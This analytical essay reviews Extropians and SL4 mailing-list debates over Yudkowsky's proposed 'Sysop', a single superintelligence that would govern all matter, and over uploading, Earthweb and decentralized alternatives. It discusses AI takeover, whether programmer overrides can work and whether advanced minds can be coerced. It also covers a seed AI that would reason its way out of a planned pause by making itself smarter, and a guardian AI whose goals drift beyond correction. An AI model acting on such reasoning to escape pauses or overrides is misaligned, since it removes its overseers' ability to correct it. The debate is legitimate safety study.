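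Den Otter thought only a superintelligence could answer whether enjoyment levels off like this. Sayke wondered whether some future pleasure might need the entire solar system, perhaps to make "a very special kind of black hole", and Yudkowsky replied that everyone would then cooperate. He told den Otter that what counted was a person's preferences now, and asked whether den Otter would rather have one six-billionth of the solar system for certain or a one-in-six-billion chance of getting it all.

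Den Otter said he would take the certain share. Someone whose enjoyment was proportional to mass would have had no preference, so his choice suggests diminishing returns. But it shows only that the whole was worth less than six billion times as much to him as one share, and Yudkowsky needed it to be worth less than about 300 times as much. Den Otter also thought the odds in the example were unrealistic. He expected his real rivals to be a small financial and technological elite, most of whom did not grasp what their machines could do, and thought the rest of humanity would "never know what hit them".

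Besides, his concern was what he called "threat control", not the mass, and Yudkowsky agreed that the differences in greed were small enough to ignore. If survival is all that counts, the two boxes do contain the same thing, and only the probabilities matter.

### Where the 30 per cent came from

Sayke reversed the numbers, giving uploading about 70 per cent and a Sysop no more than 0.1 per cent, and cheerfully admitted making them up. Both Sayke and Den Otter asked where Yudkowsky had got his. Yudkowsky answered that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air", but that the 0.1 per cent followed from symmetry, because if only one of a thousand similar people can win, each has one chance in a thousand. Den Otter concluded that the 30 per cent figure could be anything, including less than 0.1 per cent.

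Yudkowsky then argued that only estimates between 10 and 70 per cent were justifiable for a Sysop's chance of success. He rejected estimates above 70 per cent because of "the Fermi Paradox and unknowability". The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations, and he presumably meant that if building a Sysop usually worked, we might expect to see signs of one. A Sysop could fail because sufficiently intelligent minds all arrive at goals hostile to humans, or because nobody can give a mind stable goals of their choosing. But an estimate below 10 per cent would require being over 90 per cent sure of failure, and he thought nobody knew enough to be that sure.

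The upper limit is reasonable. The lower one is much weaker, because not knowing that a plan will fail is no reason to think it has a fair chance of working. A plan with five independent requirements, each with a 50 per cent chance of being met, succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's list of ways to fail also leaves out ordinary ones, such as giving the Sysop stable but wrong goals. He wrote "I'll answer for that" when den Otter remarked that an AI could correct its own errors only if its makers got the basics right.

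Den Otter accepted the range. Yudkowsky quotes him calling it somewhat optimistic but "reasonable enough", and adding that a patient facing such odds in surgery would want a cryonics team standing by to freeze the body. But den Otter claimed the same 10 to 70 per cent for uploads. He argued that they would not have to fight, because each could threaten to destroy any attacker, as the nuclear powers did under mutually assured destruction. If that had worked for "tribes of highly irrational monkeys", he argued, it should work for highly rational Powers.

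Yudkowsky wrote on 15 March that MAD would not work for nanotechnology or for Powers, partly because of the advantage of striking first. By 26 March he thought a stable balance among many Powers was physically plausible, with a probability of 20 to 40 per cent, but he did not see how anyone could get there. Each upgrade would help an upload make the next one, so the uploads would advance at different rates. The first one able to rewrite its own source code would see the "crushing necessity" of writing a Sysop before anyone else did.

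This concession makes the 0.1 per cent estimate hard to defend. If a balance, once reached, had a 30 per cent chance of holding, then even a 1 per cent chance of reaching it would raise each upload's chance of survival to about 0.4 per cent. To stay near 0.1 per cent, Yudkowsky had to be well over 99 per cent sure that the uploads would fail to keep pace with one another, although he had just told den Otter that nobody had such definite knowledge.

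His ranking of the two options is better supported. For uploading to match even a 10 per cent chance for the Sysop, den Otter would need about one chance in three of keeping a thousand self-improving rivals level, and nothing he wrote makes that likely. But if the Sysop's chance were 1 per cent, he would need only about one in thirty. So the ranking, too, depends on the weak lower limit of 10 per cent.

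### Upload first, leave or wait

Den Otter's own plan was to perfect uploading on rodents, dogs and monkeys, and then let a "dumb" AI, an advanced computer with no will of its own, upload the whole group. He suggested either launching the participants into space in separate escape capsules or putting them into one shared computer, where they could fight or merge in virtual reality. He saw an AI above human level as a last resort, for example if self-copying nanomachines were already eating the planet. Den Otter (1999) had written the year before, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could "transcend himself".

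Den Otter cared most about keeping some control. He wrote that an upload can outsmart other uploads or make deals with them, but neither a human nor an upload running on a transhuman AI's system can do either with that AI. He would "rather fight a thousand peers than one massively superior Power anytime". Yudkowsky answered, "If you have to fight, you lose. Period."

Yudkowsky also doubted that uploading could come first. Nanomachines that communicate with neurons are considerably harder to make than nanotechnological weapons, so the weapons would probably arrive before uploading offered an escape. An uploaded person would also have to upgrade a mind that did not evolve to be modified, at some risk of insanity. Den Otter thought gradual uploading was "just fancy neurosurgery". He hoped to become a superintelligence served by "mindless" Sysops that answered fully to him. Yudkowsky replied,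 convincingly, that anyone who can safely build a Sysop that answers to them can also build one that safely protects humanity.

Leaving the solar system would not solve the problem either. In March 1999, den Otter quoted Yudkowsky's estimates of a nanowar before 2015 and a seed AI around 2020, and concluded that people needed a spacecraft to escape. The two men agreed that escaping would help against nanotechnology but not against a Power. Yudkowsky told sayke that even Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, "wouldn't be far enough". Another list member, Dan Fabulich (2000), argued in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky: Both!* that there was no need to choose between spaceflight and the seed AI, because different specialists would work on each. He added that somebody could even work on the seed AI from space by radio.

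As a compromise, den Otter proposed a temporary Sysop that would upload everyone, bring them to about the same level by boosting some and slowing others, and then shut itself down. This would deal with the uneven progress that Yudkowsky considered fatal to the upload plan. But everyone would have to trust the Sysop until then, and den Otter conceded that it might change and "kill/take over everyone" before the shutdown. The newly equal Powers would also have no treaty afterwards.

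Yudkowsky argued that if many free Powers could coexist, a Sysop should be able to see this "and set us all free". Starting with a good Sysop would therefore leave open the option of a world of independent minds, while independent minds who had started a war could not easily go back and make a treaty. The argument depends on the Sysop being good, since a bad one would not free anyone.

Yudkowsky concluded that the rational choice was to develop a Sysop as fast as possible and deploy it immediately, rather than wait for an emergency. He warned den Otter that an enemy might attack the group's headquarters, that governments might ban self-improving programs, and that people might have to run untested Sysop software "with missiles on the way". He also pointed out that 150,000 people die every day.

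The deaths alone do not justify that much haste. About 55 million people died each year, or 0.9 per cent of the six billion then alive. If a failed Sysop kills everyone, a year of extra work would save more of those six billion than it lost as long as it raised the chance of success from 30 per cent to about 30.3. The case for speed therefore depends on how likely somebody else was to cause a catastrophe during that year. On that point, another list member argued that the outcome would depend on research in "thousands of labs all over the world", and that the idea of either man building or becoming the first Power was "simply a fantasy".

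## The case against a single authority, and the alternatives offered

Many list members who feared a catastrophe still did not want a Sysop. Leitl opposed any Sysop, whatever rules it enforced. Others thought it would need to know too much or would go wrong over time, and several suggested other ways to stop an aggressor.

### Leitl and absolute enforcement

Leitl told Yudkowsky in June 2002 that absolute control and absolute enforcement were "intrinsically evil", whatever kind of "deity" was in charge. He objected less to the particular rules than to the impossibility of disobeying them, so he would presumably have considered a Sysop that enforced his own morality just as evil. He also expected "iron fist" enforcement of a fixed consensus to end in stagnation, since the point of a moral consensus is that it adapts.

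Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the laws of physics are intrinsically evil. Nobody can disobey them either, so Leitl's objection can't be only that the Sysop's rule would be absolute. But gravity has no aims, so a man who falls off a cliff can't blame it as he could blame someone who pushed him. The Sysop would be more like the person who pushed him, because it would have reasons for each refusal and could have decided otherwise.

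The comparison with slavery is much better. Present-day societies use police and prisons to enforce their bans on slavery, and they do not fully succeed. Yudkowsky could not see what extra evil a Sysop would introduce by making slavery physically impossible, since threats of punishment only add fear and pain. However, incomplete enforcement allows people to disobey a bad law. Americans who helped people escape from slavery in the 1850s were breaking the Fugitive Slave Act, and a perfect enforcer of that law would have sent every fugitive back. Leitl's objection is therefore strongest where the rules may be mistaken.

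Yudkowsky expected the AI to correct mistaken rules instead of following a fixed list from its programmers. It would study their moral judgments, work out how they had reached them, and keep improving the results, leaving out anything peculiar to the programmers. If absolute enforcement was evil, he argued, a Friendly AI should be able to see that too, and would presumably read Leitl's post one day. So Leitl could be right about the Sysop and still have no reason to fear a Friendly AI. Leitl feared one anyway, because he trusted nobody "who goes on two legs" to build it. The two men had moved on to whether anybody could make an AI Friendly, and they never settled the question about enforcement.

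Leitl also complained that a singleton removes a great deal of choice from the world. Yudkowsky answered that society and physics already left him far fewer choices than he would have inside a Friendly singleton. He added that if several parties had root access, people might need very harsh social rules to live together safely. He had made a similar point in March 2001 with a "Standing Challenge" to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but that a Sysop wouldn't let them do. Jim Fehlinger quoted the challenge in a reply. Having full control of nanobots did not count as an answer, because respondents had to say what they wanted to do with them.

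The challenge is hard to meet, partly because it excludes the answer Leitl and Worley would have given. They objected to anyone having the power to refuse them, even if nobody ever used it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such power domination. One of his examples is a slave whose kindly master never interferes, so a list of what the slave does all day would not show that he is unfree.

In August 2001, a list member who posted as Reason argued that even a libertarian society needs coercion, because someone has to stop the people who would set up a different system, and that the Sysop was just a technological form of this. Brian Atkins preferred to say that everyone under a Sysop would be "ABSOLUTELY FREE", except that they could not interfere with the unwilling. He thought it would involve less central planning than the United States, which has many one-size-fits-all laws. Reason's description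 is more candid, because enforcing Atkins's exception is coercion, though it would be narrow by the standards of any existing state.

### Names and the fear of minds

In March 2000, den Otter asked the list to imagine a government proposing to give everybody a chip implant that would monitor their behaviour and correct it where necessary, so that nobody could intentionally harm anyone else. He guessed that most members would be appalled, and asked why the same system should be acceptable if a superintelligence ran it.

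Yudkowsky answered that the implants would be unacceptable because humans would run them. Humans, he argued, evolved to be corruptible and have an "incredibly bad track record" with such powers. He wrote that an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after human women. Natural selection worked mainly on individuals, so human moral reasoning tends to favour whoever is doing the reasoning. He saw no reason to expect this bias in a mind that could think of itself as part of a design as easily as it could think of itself as an individual.

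This is a good answer about corruption, in which a well-meaning ruler starts to serve himself, but it does not cover an AI that has the wrong goal from the start. Den Otter raised a version of that problem when he wrote that a fully rational mind would dislike "loose ends" and might get rid of people for that reason. Yudkowsky replied that wiping out humanity might make sense for an AI protecting its goal of manufacturing shoes, but not for one whose goal was to protect humanity. That holds if the goal is exactly right. An AI whose only goal was to prevent violations of volition could kill everyone, which would be a last round of violations but would leave nobody to commit more. Yudkowsky's reply depends on the further goal he gave his version, that humans be "all that they can be".

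The argument about human rulers came up again in December 2001, this time over the name "Sysop". Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, had been trying out alternatives. He suggested "Prefect", which amused him because it is an anagram of "Perfect", as well as "Monitor", "Custodian", "Protector" and "Steward". He considered "Steward" the least offensive of these, but found the idea itself "rather offensive however it's parsed".

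Yudkowsky thought this last remark was revealing. He argued that someone who dislikes the idea will pick a name that recalls what he dislikes about it, and will then never reach a rational argument, which ought to start from a neutral term. He could have accepted "Protector", because it doesn't specify how or why something is protected. The other names all suggested political and moral authority among humans.

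He had a point, but "Sysop" wasn't neutral either, because sysops had power over their users. Sandberg had warned in August that outsiders would hear a plan to build "a computer to rule the world", and a different name probably wouldn't have prevented that.

Yudkowsky attributed the hostility to "a phobia of minds". He thought the fear made sense towards human minds, but that people extended it to all minds because their ancestors never met another kind. In Worley's Unix Scenario, where the controlling layer is not conscious, he said people see physical rules and feel safe, whereas they see a Sysop as an extreme sort of tribal chief who will boss them around. He argued that a superintelligence's lack of any desire to boss people around can protect them as solidly as a physical law that prevents it from doing so. Such a superintelligence would be no more concerned with people's "midnight assignations"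 than if they took place outside the solar system's light cone, where nothing that happens can affect us.

This might explain why people would fear a Sysop even if it were safe, but it is not evidence that a Sysop would be safe. Nobody knows what an unfamiliar mind will want, and that is a reason for fear that has nothing to do with chiefs. Yudkowsky later gave this reason himself at the 2026 reunion debate, where, according to Mindplex, he argued that an AI need not hate you to kill you and only has to want your atoms for something else.

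The comparison with human rulers has lasted. *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a summary of a 2025 blog post by a writer called Axio, describes a talk that Yudkowsky gave to five people at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. The audience was amused and objected that a "benevolent dictator is still dictator, even on silicon". Axio considers Yudkowsky's later call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence the same mistake in reverse, since both positions are absolute. But both also follow from Yudkowsky's long-held belief that nobody will be able to restrain a superintelligence once it exists. He changed his mind about how likely people are to give it the right goals.

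### Who monitors the Sysop?

In reply to den Otter, Yudkowsky rejected a programmer override because of the anxiety it would cause. This is an odd reason, since the anxiety would mostly come before the Sysop existed, while the danger of having no override would mostly come afterwards.

Yudkowsky could have given better reasons against an override. It would give power over the whole solar system to a human with all the weaknesses he had just described. That September, he told Alex Bokov, another list member, that nobody should entrust such power to any human, including Yudkowsky himself, because even benevolent humans "are just not that smart". He and den Otter also agreed that you cannot coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even if you write its source code. If so, an override would work only while the Sysop was willing to obey it. It could still help if a well-meaning Sysop had made a mistake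 it could not see, but it would be useless against a hostile one.

Yudkowsky wrote that without an override, "We'll just have to get it right the first time". He meant building an AI that could tolerate flaws, since he did not expect to build a flawless one. The programmers would give the AI suggestions and the reasons for them, and he considered a suggestion stable only if the AI would come up with it again after somebody deleted it. If the programmers forgot something important, an AI that understood what they wanted could supply it. But a mistake in the AI's understanding of its purpose might be equally hard to delete.

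The same principle led Yudkowsky to doubt a plan to pause the AI's growth. At this stage he believed sufficiently intelligent minds might discover an objective morality, which den Otter did not want to live under. Yudkowsky had considered a seed AI that would pause before it became intelligent enough to discover one. It would upload humanity, give everyone a couple of thousand subjective millennia to enjoy themselves, and then continue growing. The pause would take only "a few objective hours". But the AI would be unsure whether pausing was right, and could find out by making itself a little smarter. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning was correct and that nobody could argue the AI out of it.

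Den Otter pointed out that a simple glitch might change the Sysop's mind as thoroughly as any moral discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that den Otter would have the right to hold him fully responsible if he failed to make an unbiased estimate of how likely this was. He did not offer an estimate, and a serious glitch might leave nobody to hold him responsible.

Fehlinger was more worried about slow changes. He reasoned in March 2001 that the Sysop would have to keep improving itself, perhaps for ever, to stay ahead of clients who kept growing. Over so much time it might "mutate in some unforeseen way" and need a "mid-Eternity course correction". It would also be stuck as protector while everyone else was free to change, which reminded him of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew.

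Yudkowsky answered that nobody would program the AI to be a Sysop, so it could give up the role if the arrangement failed. This addresses the HAL problem, because the AI would not be stuck with a job it could no longer do properly. But it doesn't help if the Sysop itself has become, in Fehlinger's phrase, "a little dotty", since the Sysop would be the one deciding whether anything was wrong.

Engineers can catch some such errors by running several copies and letting them vote. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of developing a fault in a given period, the chance that at least two do so is about three in a trillion. But voting works only for random damage. If the Sysop changed gradually because of what it learned, its copies would probably learn the same things and change in the same way, so the vote would not catch the error.

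### What the Sysop would have to know

Leitl raised his technical objections before his moral ones. In *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Leitl (2000) asked how anyone could predict what a seed AI would become after growing by many orders of magnitude. He also asked how one piece of code could formally predict another "in all contexts", given Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Finally, he asked what would happen if the Sysop was spread over many computers and some of them rejected a decision made by another.

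Yudkowsky replied the same day that he was not proposing formal predictions. He said he could tell a skyscraper from a hut without being able to predict its molecules or say exactly where skyscrapers begin. He did not expect the parts of a single mind to disagree about motives, any more than he expected them to "come up with different laws of arithmetic". On the limits of prediction, he wrote "Godel be damned" and said he could predict for a million years ahead that the Sun would not explode naturally.

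All this is a fair answer to someone demanding proof. But the example of the Sun is less reassuring than it looks, because it involves no deception. A person who wants to hurt his neighbour will look for whatever act the Sysop is least able to recognise.

Sandberg turned the point about Gödel into a dilemma in August 2001. He wrote that there are probably "undecidable threats", things that no finite amount of computation can show to be dangerous or safe. The Sysop must either keep people within the limited range of things it can check, which goes against the transhumanist hope of unlimited growth, or let some of these threats in. Brian Atkins asked for an example. He thought the Sysop could find out what anything does by simulating it, unless the thing was "bigger" than the Sysop.

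The standard example of an undecidable question is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method answers this for every program, but his proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, reminded SL4 readers that the problem is solvable in principle on any real computer. A program with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. Everything in the solar system is finite, so Sandberg's claim is too strong if he meant it literally.

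In practice, checking every state of even a small program would take too long. A program with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. If the Sysop turned the whole solar system into Drexler's mechanical computers, it could perform about 10⁵¹ operations a second, and stepping through that many states would take about 6 × 10³¹ years. Most programs are far easier to judge, but an attacker can choose a hard one. He could build a device that does nothing until he enters a secret 300-bit key, and encrypt the harmful instructions with the same key. The Sysop could simulate the device indefinitely without seeing it do anything.

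Even so, the Sysop need not solve the puzzle. Once the attacker enters the key, the device has to request some physical change, and the Sysop can refuse it then. A guardian that controls every action does not have to predict as much as one that inspects things beforehand and then lets them go. Atkins was therefore right to resist the argument from undecidability, but wrong to do so on the grounds that the Sysop could simulate everything in advance. The Sysop would still miss harm that no single request reveals, such as a series of gifts and conversations that ruins somebody over ten years. Whether that counts as a violation depends on consent.

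Sandberg's second argument against "enlightened despots" was that they cannot exist, because such a ruler would need accurate information about everybody's preferences. An AI might do better than a human king, but it would have to handle about as much information as all of society does, and it would have to grow whenever something in society became more complex. Sandberg concluded that either growth stops or people end up inside an ever larger system that spends most of its resources monitoring itself.

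Atkins distinguished the Sysop's intelligence from its capacity. It would have to be as intelligent as its most intelligent client, but it could cover more people by adding copies of itself, so he expected a "relatively stable underlying cost", like that of electricity or government.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that watching a mind takes *f* times the computing power the mind itself uses. The Sysop's share of all computing power is then *f*/(1 + *f*), however many minds there are. At *f* = 0.01 it is about 1 per cent, and at *f* = 1 it is half. Leitl's 2002 estimate of 90 per cent requires *f* = 9. Sandberg's spiral begins only if *f* rises as society grows, and he did not show that it would. *f* might rise because a larger population can form more conspiracies, which Atkins's standard of matching the cleverest individual ignores.

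The Sysop would also need much less information than a despot who decides what everyone gets and so has to know what everyone wants. It would mostly need to know whether the affected person agrees to a particular act, and it could often ask. Atkins therefore made the stronger argument about how much the Sysop would require, although neither man could estimate *f*.

Sandberg also argued that the Sysop might run into something deadly while searching for threats, and that humanity might then die out because the Sysop had never allowed "the necessary dispersal and freedom". Atkins replied, less convincingly, that the Sysop would warn everyone it could. A warning helps little if everyone depends on the system that has just failed, and under Yudkowsky's scheme even a traveller to Alpha Centauri takes the Sysop along.

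### Bone and the "most perfect universe"

Jeff Bone argued on SL4 in December 2001 that no guardian could remove all risk. He recalled an actuary's analysis that found people free of disease, old age and violence would still live only about 600 years on average before an accident killed them. He said nearly everyone would be dead by about 1,200 years. This is a slight overstatement, because about 14 per cent of people would live that long if accidents struck at a constant rate.

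Brian Atkins thought that a superintelligence could predict or prevent earthquakes. Bone responded with other dangers: a nearby supernova, an interstellar cloud of dark matter, and a particle accelerator experiment that made the vacuum of space collapse. He admitted that most of his examples were probably "pure fantasy", but was sure there were whole classes of risk that nobody had considered. He thought that trying to eliminate involuntary risk was quixotic, but that minimizing it was sensible.

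Atkins had written that a Sysop was not about perfect safety, and that he saw nothing unworthy in preventing 99.999 per cent of "bad stuff", or even 10 per cent. Preventing 99.999 per cent of the accidents Bone described would raise the average lifespan from 600 years to 60 million, while preventing 10 per cent would raise it to 667. Both are improvements, but people might reasonably accept much more supervision for the first than for the second.

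Bone's main fear was that people would put safety ahead of progress. He was writing three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and thought that security fears were already eroding civil liberties. A superintelligence taking over worried him less, because he considered it unavoidable. He wrote that "safe" is a subjective judgment, so it might be dangerous even to ask a superintelligence to make the world safe. Atkins had said that a Sysop was about creating "the most perfect universe possible", and Bone answered that perhaps no definition of such a universe would ever satisfy everyone.

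This was a fair criticism of Atkins, who had promised more than the scenario required. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who had told Leitl in September 2000 that he was asking the Sysop only for friendliness and respect for individual rights, not for the best of all possible worlds. Under that rule, people could take whatever risks they liked with their own lives.

Bone also objected to Atkins's claim that a mind which stayed Friendly would never turn into something "not worth the risks". He called it tautological, and he was right, because it follows from the meaning of "Friendly" and doesn't show whether a real AI will be Friendly. He still told the Institute that he was rooting for it and that its plan was "the best shot we've got today".

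### Earthweb

In August 2001, Brian Atkins challenged the Extropians to name a stable future other than "Sysop or total death". Bokov had already proposed one in September 2000, an Earthweb, named after a science-fiction novel by Marc Stiegler. It would combine the judgments of people all over the world through markets and reputations. One method is Hanson's "idea futures", in which people bet on disputed questions and the prices show what the crowd believes. Bokov agreed that a superintelligence could do everything an Earthweb could. But he thought an Earthweb would be easier to build, friendly to human goals by definition, and possibly enough to prevent a technological disaster.

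An Earthweb would stop an aggressor in much the same way as a Sysop. Nanotechnology would run under an operating system for matter, or "MatterOS", that would refuse forbidden commands. Bokov asked why enforcement should be harder if the orders came from a human consensus instead of one AI. The question separated the power to block an action from the authority to decide which actions to block, both of which Yudkowsky had given to the Sysop.

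Yudkowsky argued that a MatterOS could not be separated from superintelligence, and said the one he had in mind was "not literally an OS". Programmers had failed to make Java's sandboxes secure, so he thought a MatterOS designed by humans would be easy to break, and somebody would write a superintelligence that took it over. He also had no confidence in any decision process whose only intelligent parts were human, such as the Earthweb. It might make stupid mistakes, especially about an emotional issue it was facing for the first time. He expected the first versions to consist of "six billion people shouting their prejudices at top volume", and thought an Earthweb could at most be a temporary stage on the way to something like a Sysop.

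The criticism of the MatterOS is convincing if self-improving AI is as close as Yudkowsky believed. An Earthweb of biological humans would also be too slow, since its members might need a day to agree on a threat that had developed in a second. Bokov's phrase "by definition friendly" is also weak, because a consensus is friendly to the people who make it up, and the victims in a hell polis might be a minority whom nobody else cared about. But unlike the Sysop, Bokov's proposal was something people in 2000 could start building and testing on small problems.

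### The Unix Scenario

Unix is a family of operating systems in which every file has an owner and a short set of permissions. If a user tries to change someone else's file without permission, the system checks the permissions and refuses, without making any judgment. Only "root", the operator's account, can override the permissions. In Worley's scenario, as Yudkowsky described it, reality would work like this, and "root" would not be a conscious process. An aggressor who tried to turn his neighbour's house into dust would be unable to do so.

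An unconscious layer would meet several objections to the Sysop. It has no motives that could go wrong and cannot become senile, so Fehlinger would have had less to worry about. It would not satisfy Leitl, because enforcement would be as absolute as before. It would also lose the Sysop's main advantage, its judgment. Mechanical rules can stop one person's machines from touching another person's matter, but they cannot detect a forged signature, and nobody would be there to notice a mistake in the rules. Yudkowsky granted that Worley's version was psychologically superior but thought it less plausible.

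People still dispute how far such a layer can be trusted. In Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a four-hour conversation about the risks of superintelligence, Miller, the computer scientist who coined "nanarchy", argues for decentralizing power and preserving human institutions. Two of the topics discussed are directly relevant to Worley's idea. One is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires. The other is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which it has no permission to touch. A proof about software assumes that the hardware works correctly, and Rowhammer exploits cases in which it does not. In 2000, Yudkowsky hoped that a superintelligence that knew all the laws of physics would leave no such gap.

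### A world without a centre

Sandberg rejected Brian Atkins's demand for a stable alternative. "Stable states are dead states", Sandberg wrote, and proposed an "eternally growing selforganised critical state" in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. The term comes from physics, where the usual illustration is a sandpile. If you drop grains one at a time, the pile steepens until the next grain may move nothing or set off a slide of any size. Small slides are far more common than very large ones.

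In a world without a single authority, nobody would stop every aggressor in advance. The first victims might have no protection, but others would learn from the attack, build defences and copy whatever worked. Because people would be spread out, some would be beyond an attacker's reach. Sandberg, who was not a pacifist, wrote that September that he opposed anyone initiating force, whether philosophers or posthumans, but would still prepare for "dangerous eventualities".

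Atkins called this gambling. Whether it is a good gamble depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, which Sandberg did not try to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster killing at least a thousand people happens once a year. If the frequency falls in proportion to size, a disaster that kills six billion happens about once every six million years. If it falls only with the square root of size, such a disaster happens about once every 2,400 years.

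In the first case, if the population doubled every century and kept spreading out, the chance that a disaster would ever kill everyone would fall to about one in 30,000, so Sandberg had good reason to want endless growth. But an intelligent aggressor, unlike a sandslide, would seek out survivors, and could make the largest disasters much more common than we would expect from the smaller ones.

Sandberg questioned whether such aggressors were likely. He wrote that the case for a Sysop assumes that certain technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that the only remedy is to keep them in as few hands as possible. He considered both assumptions debatable. Atkins denied relying on them and said that he would not like a catastrophe that killed "only" 100,000 people either. This reply was weak, because people might prevent a catastrophe of that size by much less drastic means than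 putting all matter under one mind. Only a more extreme danger would justify that remedy.

According to Yudkowsky, Leitl suggested an alternative in a private chat. A small group of uploads would delay enhancing their own intelligence until they had scanned a few million people, suspended them, and distributed them around the solar system. An aggressor would then have faced millions of scattered minds that had all started at the same level. Leitl later told the list that this was just a sample scenario and that, being "just a monkey", he had no specific plan. He said his instructions to a seed AI that was about to take off would be an emergency shutdown or plenty of high explosive, and a report to the "Turing police", who would track down its makers.

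Yudkowsky thought any world with enough computing power to upload millions of people would already have AI running in somebody's basement. He also thought trying to slow research would stop the wrong people first: universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. He compared Leitl's position to voting to ban all existential risks.

Yudkowsky has since moved a long way towards Leitl on both points. In the reunion debate of January 2026, he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb the data centres of any country that built a superintelligence. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the debate from Stellar Moments, he also expressed some hope for a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of the group, watch what happened, and work carefully towards greater intelligence.

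Neither this summary nor Mindplex's report mentions the Sysop, but the old disagreement about central control clearly continued. Max More objected that preventing AI everywhere would take a global authoritarian regime, which would itself threaten human freedom. Sandberg again preferred several imperfect layers of defence to one perfect one, and conceded that the layers would eventually fail. But he no longer dismissed central control altogether. He said that nuclear weapons require it, that antivirus companies and friendly hackers can keep computer viruses in check without it, and that AI may fall somewhere in between.

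## Deciding what violates someone's volition

A man who aims a laser at his neighbour's house is an easy case for a Sysop, because nobody doubts that the neighbour is a person, that the house is hers or that she would object. If any of these were in doubt, the Sysop would have to make a moral judgment before it could protect anyone. Yudkowsky hoped to leave most such judgments to individuals, but members of the Extropians list soon thought of cases where that is impossible.

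### Volition-based Friendliness

Yudkowsky called the rule "volition-based Friendliness". It has a negative part, against involuntary pain, death and alteration, and a positive part, in favour of doing what people ask. The negative part takes priority, and it also requires the AI to try to do something about such harms if it sees them. The Sysop would therefore refuse your request to upload and upgrade your brother against his will, even if you were right that he would be happier.

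The rule is appealing because the AI can follow it without knowing what makes a life good. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether death is always bad for the person who dies. Yudkowsky left that question to each person. In his view, nobody should be able to interfere if you choose to live, and "in all probability" nobody should if you choose to die. He suspected that volition might be the only part of Friendliness that matters, in which case death would be wrong only when somebody doesn't want to die. But he added that nobody could be that sure about ethics, and that "quite a bit" remained to argue about.

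Yudkowsky's favourite passage in Egan's *Diaspora* is an example. In a polis, nobody can intervene in a citizen's mind without consent, so a citizen who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of years, too confused to authorise help or choose death. Yudkowsky annotated the passage with questions. He asked how the polis defined "self-aware" and "consent", and whether the citizen could have foreseen the madness and authorised treatment in advance.

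Suppose she did not. Treating her would be an involuntary alteration, which the AI must not cause. Leaving her alone would prolong involuntary pain, which the AI should do something about. Treatment could be justified by arguing that she would have agreed to it if asked while she was well, but this replaces what she wills with what she would will. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) later made the same change for everybody.

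The rule is also hard to apply when one person's wish is about other people. In the 2001 paper, Yudkowsky imagines a woman who wants the AI to give half the usual weight to requests from people whose surnames start with P, and who says she will suffer mental anguish if they are equal citizens. Yudkowsky would answer that everyone counts equally and that this overrides her anguish. Most people would surely agree, but that answer does not come from volition, because her pain is as involuntary as anyone else's.

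The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such wishes "external preferences" and argued for leaving them out when a government adds up what its citizens want. The Sysop would need to exclude them too. Yudkowsky later suggested detecting a violation by checking whose property it touches. That rule would exclude such wishes, because her neighbours' equality touches nothing she owns. Somebody would still have to decide that people can own their houses but not their place in a hierarchy.

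### The answers to the Standing Challenge

To win the Standing Challenge, someone had to name something that "you should be able to do" but that the Sysop would prevent. The word "should" makes this very hard. A wrong act doesn't qualify, because you should not be able to do it, and a harmless act qualifies only if the Sysop mistakenly forbids it.

Yudkowsky replied to Bradbury, Corwin and Fehlinger between 11.37 and 11.59 on the same night, according to the list archive's timestamps, so his answers were first thoughts. They are still useful because he had to say whether particular acts were wrong.

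Justin Corwin wanted to model some minds at or slightly below human level to investigate a minor point in game theory. Most of them would be hurt during the experiment, and all of them would die at the end, when he reclaimed the mass they ran on. Yudkowsky asked whether Corwin would like to find out that he was only a model in someone's imagination, with no rights as a citizen. Corwin would have to keep the simulation coarse enough that it produced no citizens and study his question more abstractly, which Yudkowsky did not expect to be a problem.

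The reply holds for the experiment that Corwin described. If the minds are people, killing them over a minor point in game theory is murder by any ordinary standard, and game theorists rarely need people anyway. Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980 compared strategies for a repeated game by playing short computer programs against each other. An experiment on how people recover from grief would be harder to replace. By forbidding it, the Sysop would keep us from learning some things, as research-ethics committees do now.

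But the Sysop would need to know when a simulation becomes detailed enough to be a citizen. A series of a thousand simulations could run from a full human mind down to a thermostat, each slightly simpler than the one before. Yudkowsky recognised only citizens and non-citizens. Somewhere in the series, a mind with full rights, including ownership of the matter it runs on, would therefore be next to an almost identical program that Corwin may delete to free up space.

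Bradbury complained that this made consciousness all or nothing. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can create a mind "so weak that you can boss it around". Bradbury said he would then build things that looked, walked and talked like conscious beings but fell outside the Sysop's definition. Yudkowsky fully approved, and recommended such "zombies" for historical simulations.

The Sysop would then have to tell a zombie from a person who behaves the same way, and Yudkowsky could not have explained how. In the 2001 paper, he wrote about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, "I don't understand them and neither do you." A superintelligence might understand them. If it did not, it might let Corwin kill people, or it might give living space and legal rights to zombies.

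Bradbury also saw a parallel with animal rights, but Yudkowsky replied only that the rule would not hold back exploration. He had said that all minds, weak or strong, are independent, and if that includes mice, the Sysop would have to protect them from cats.

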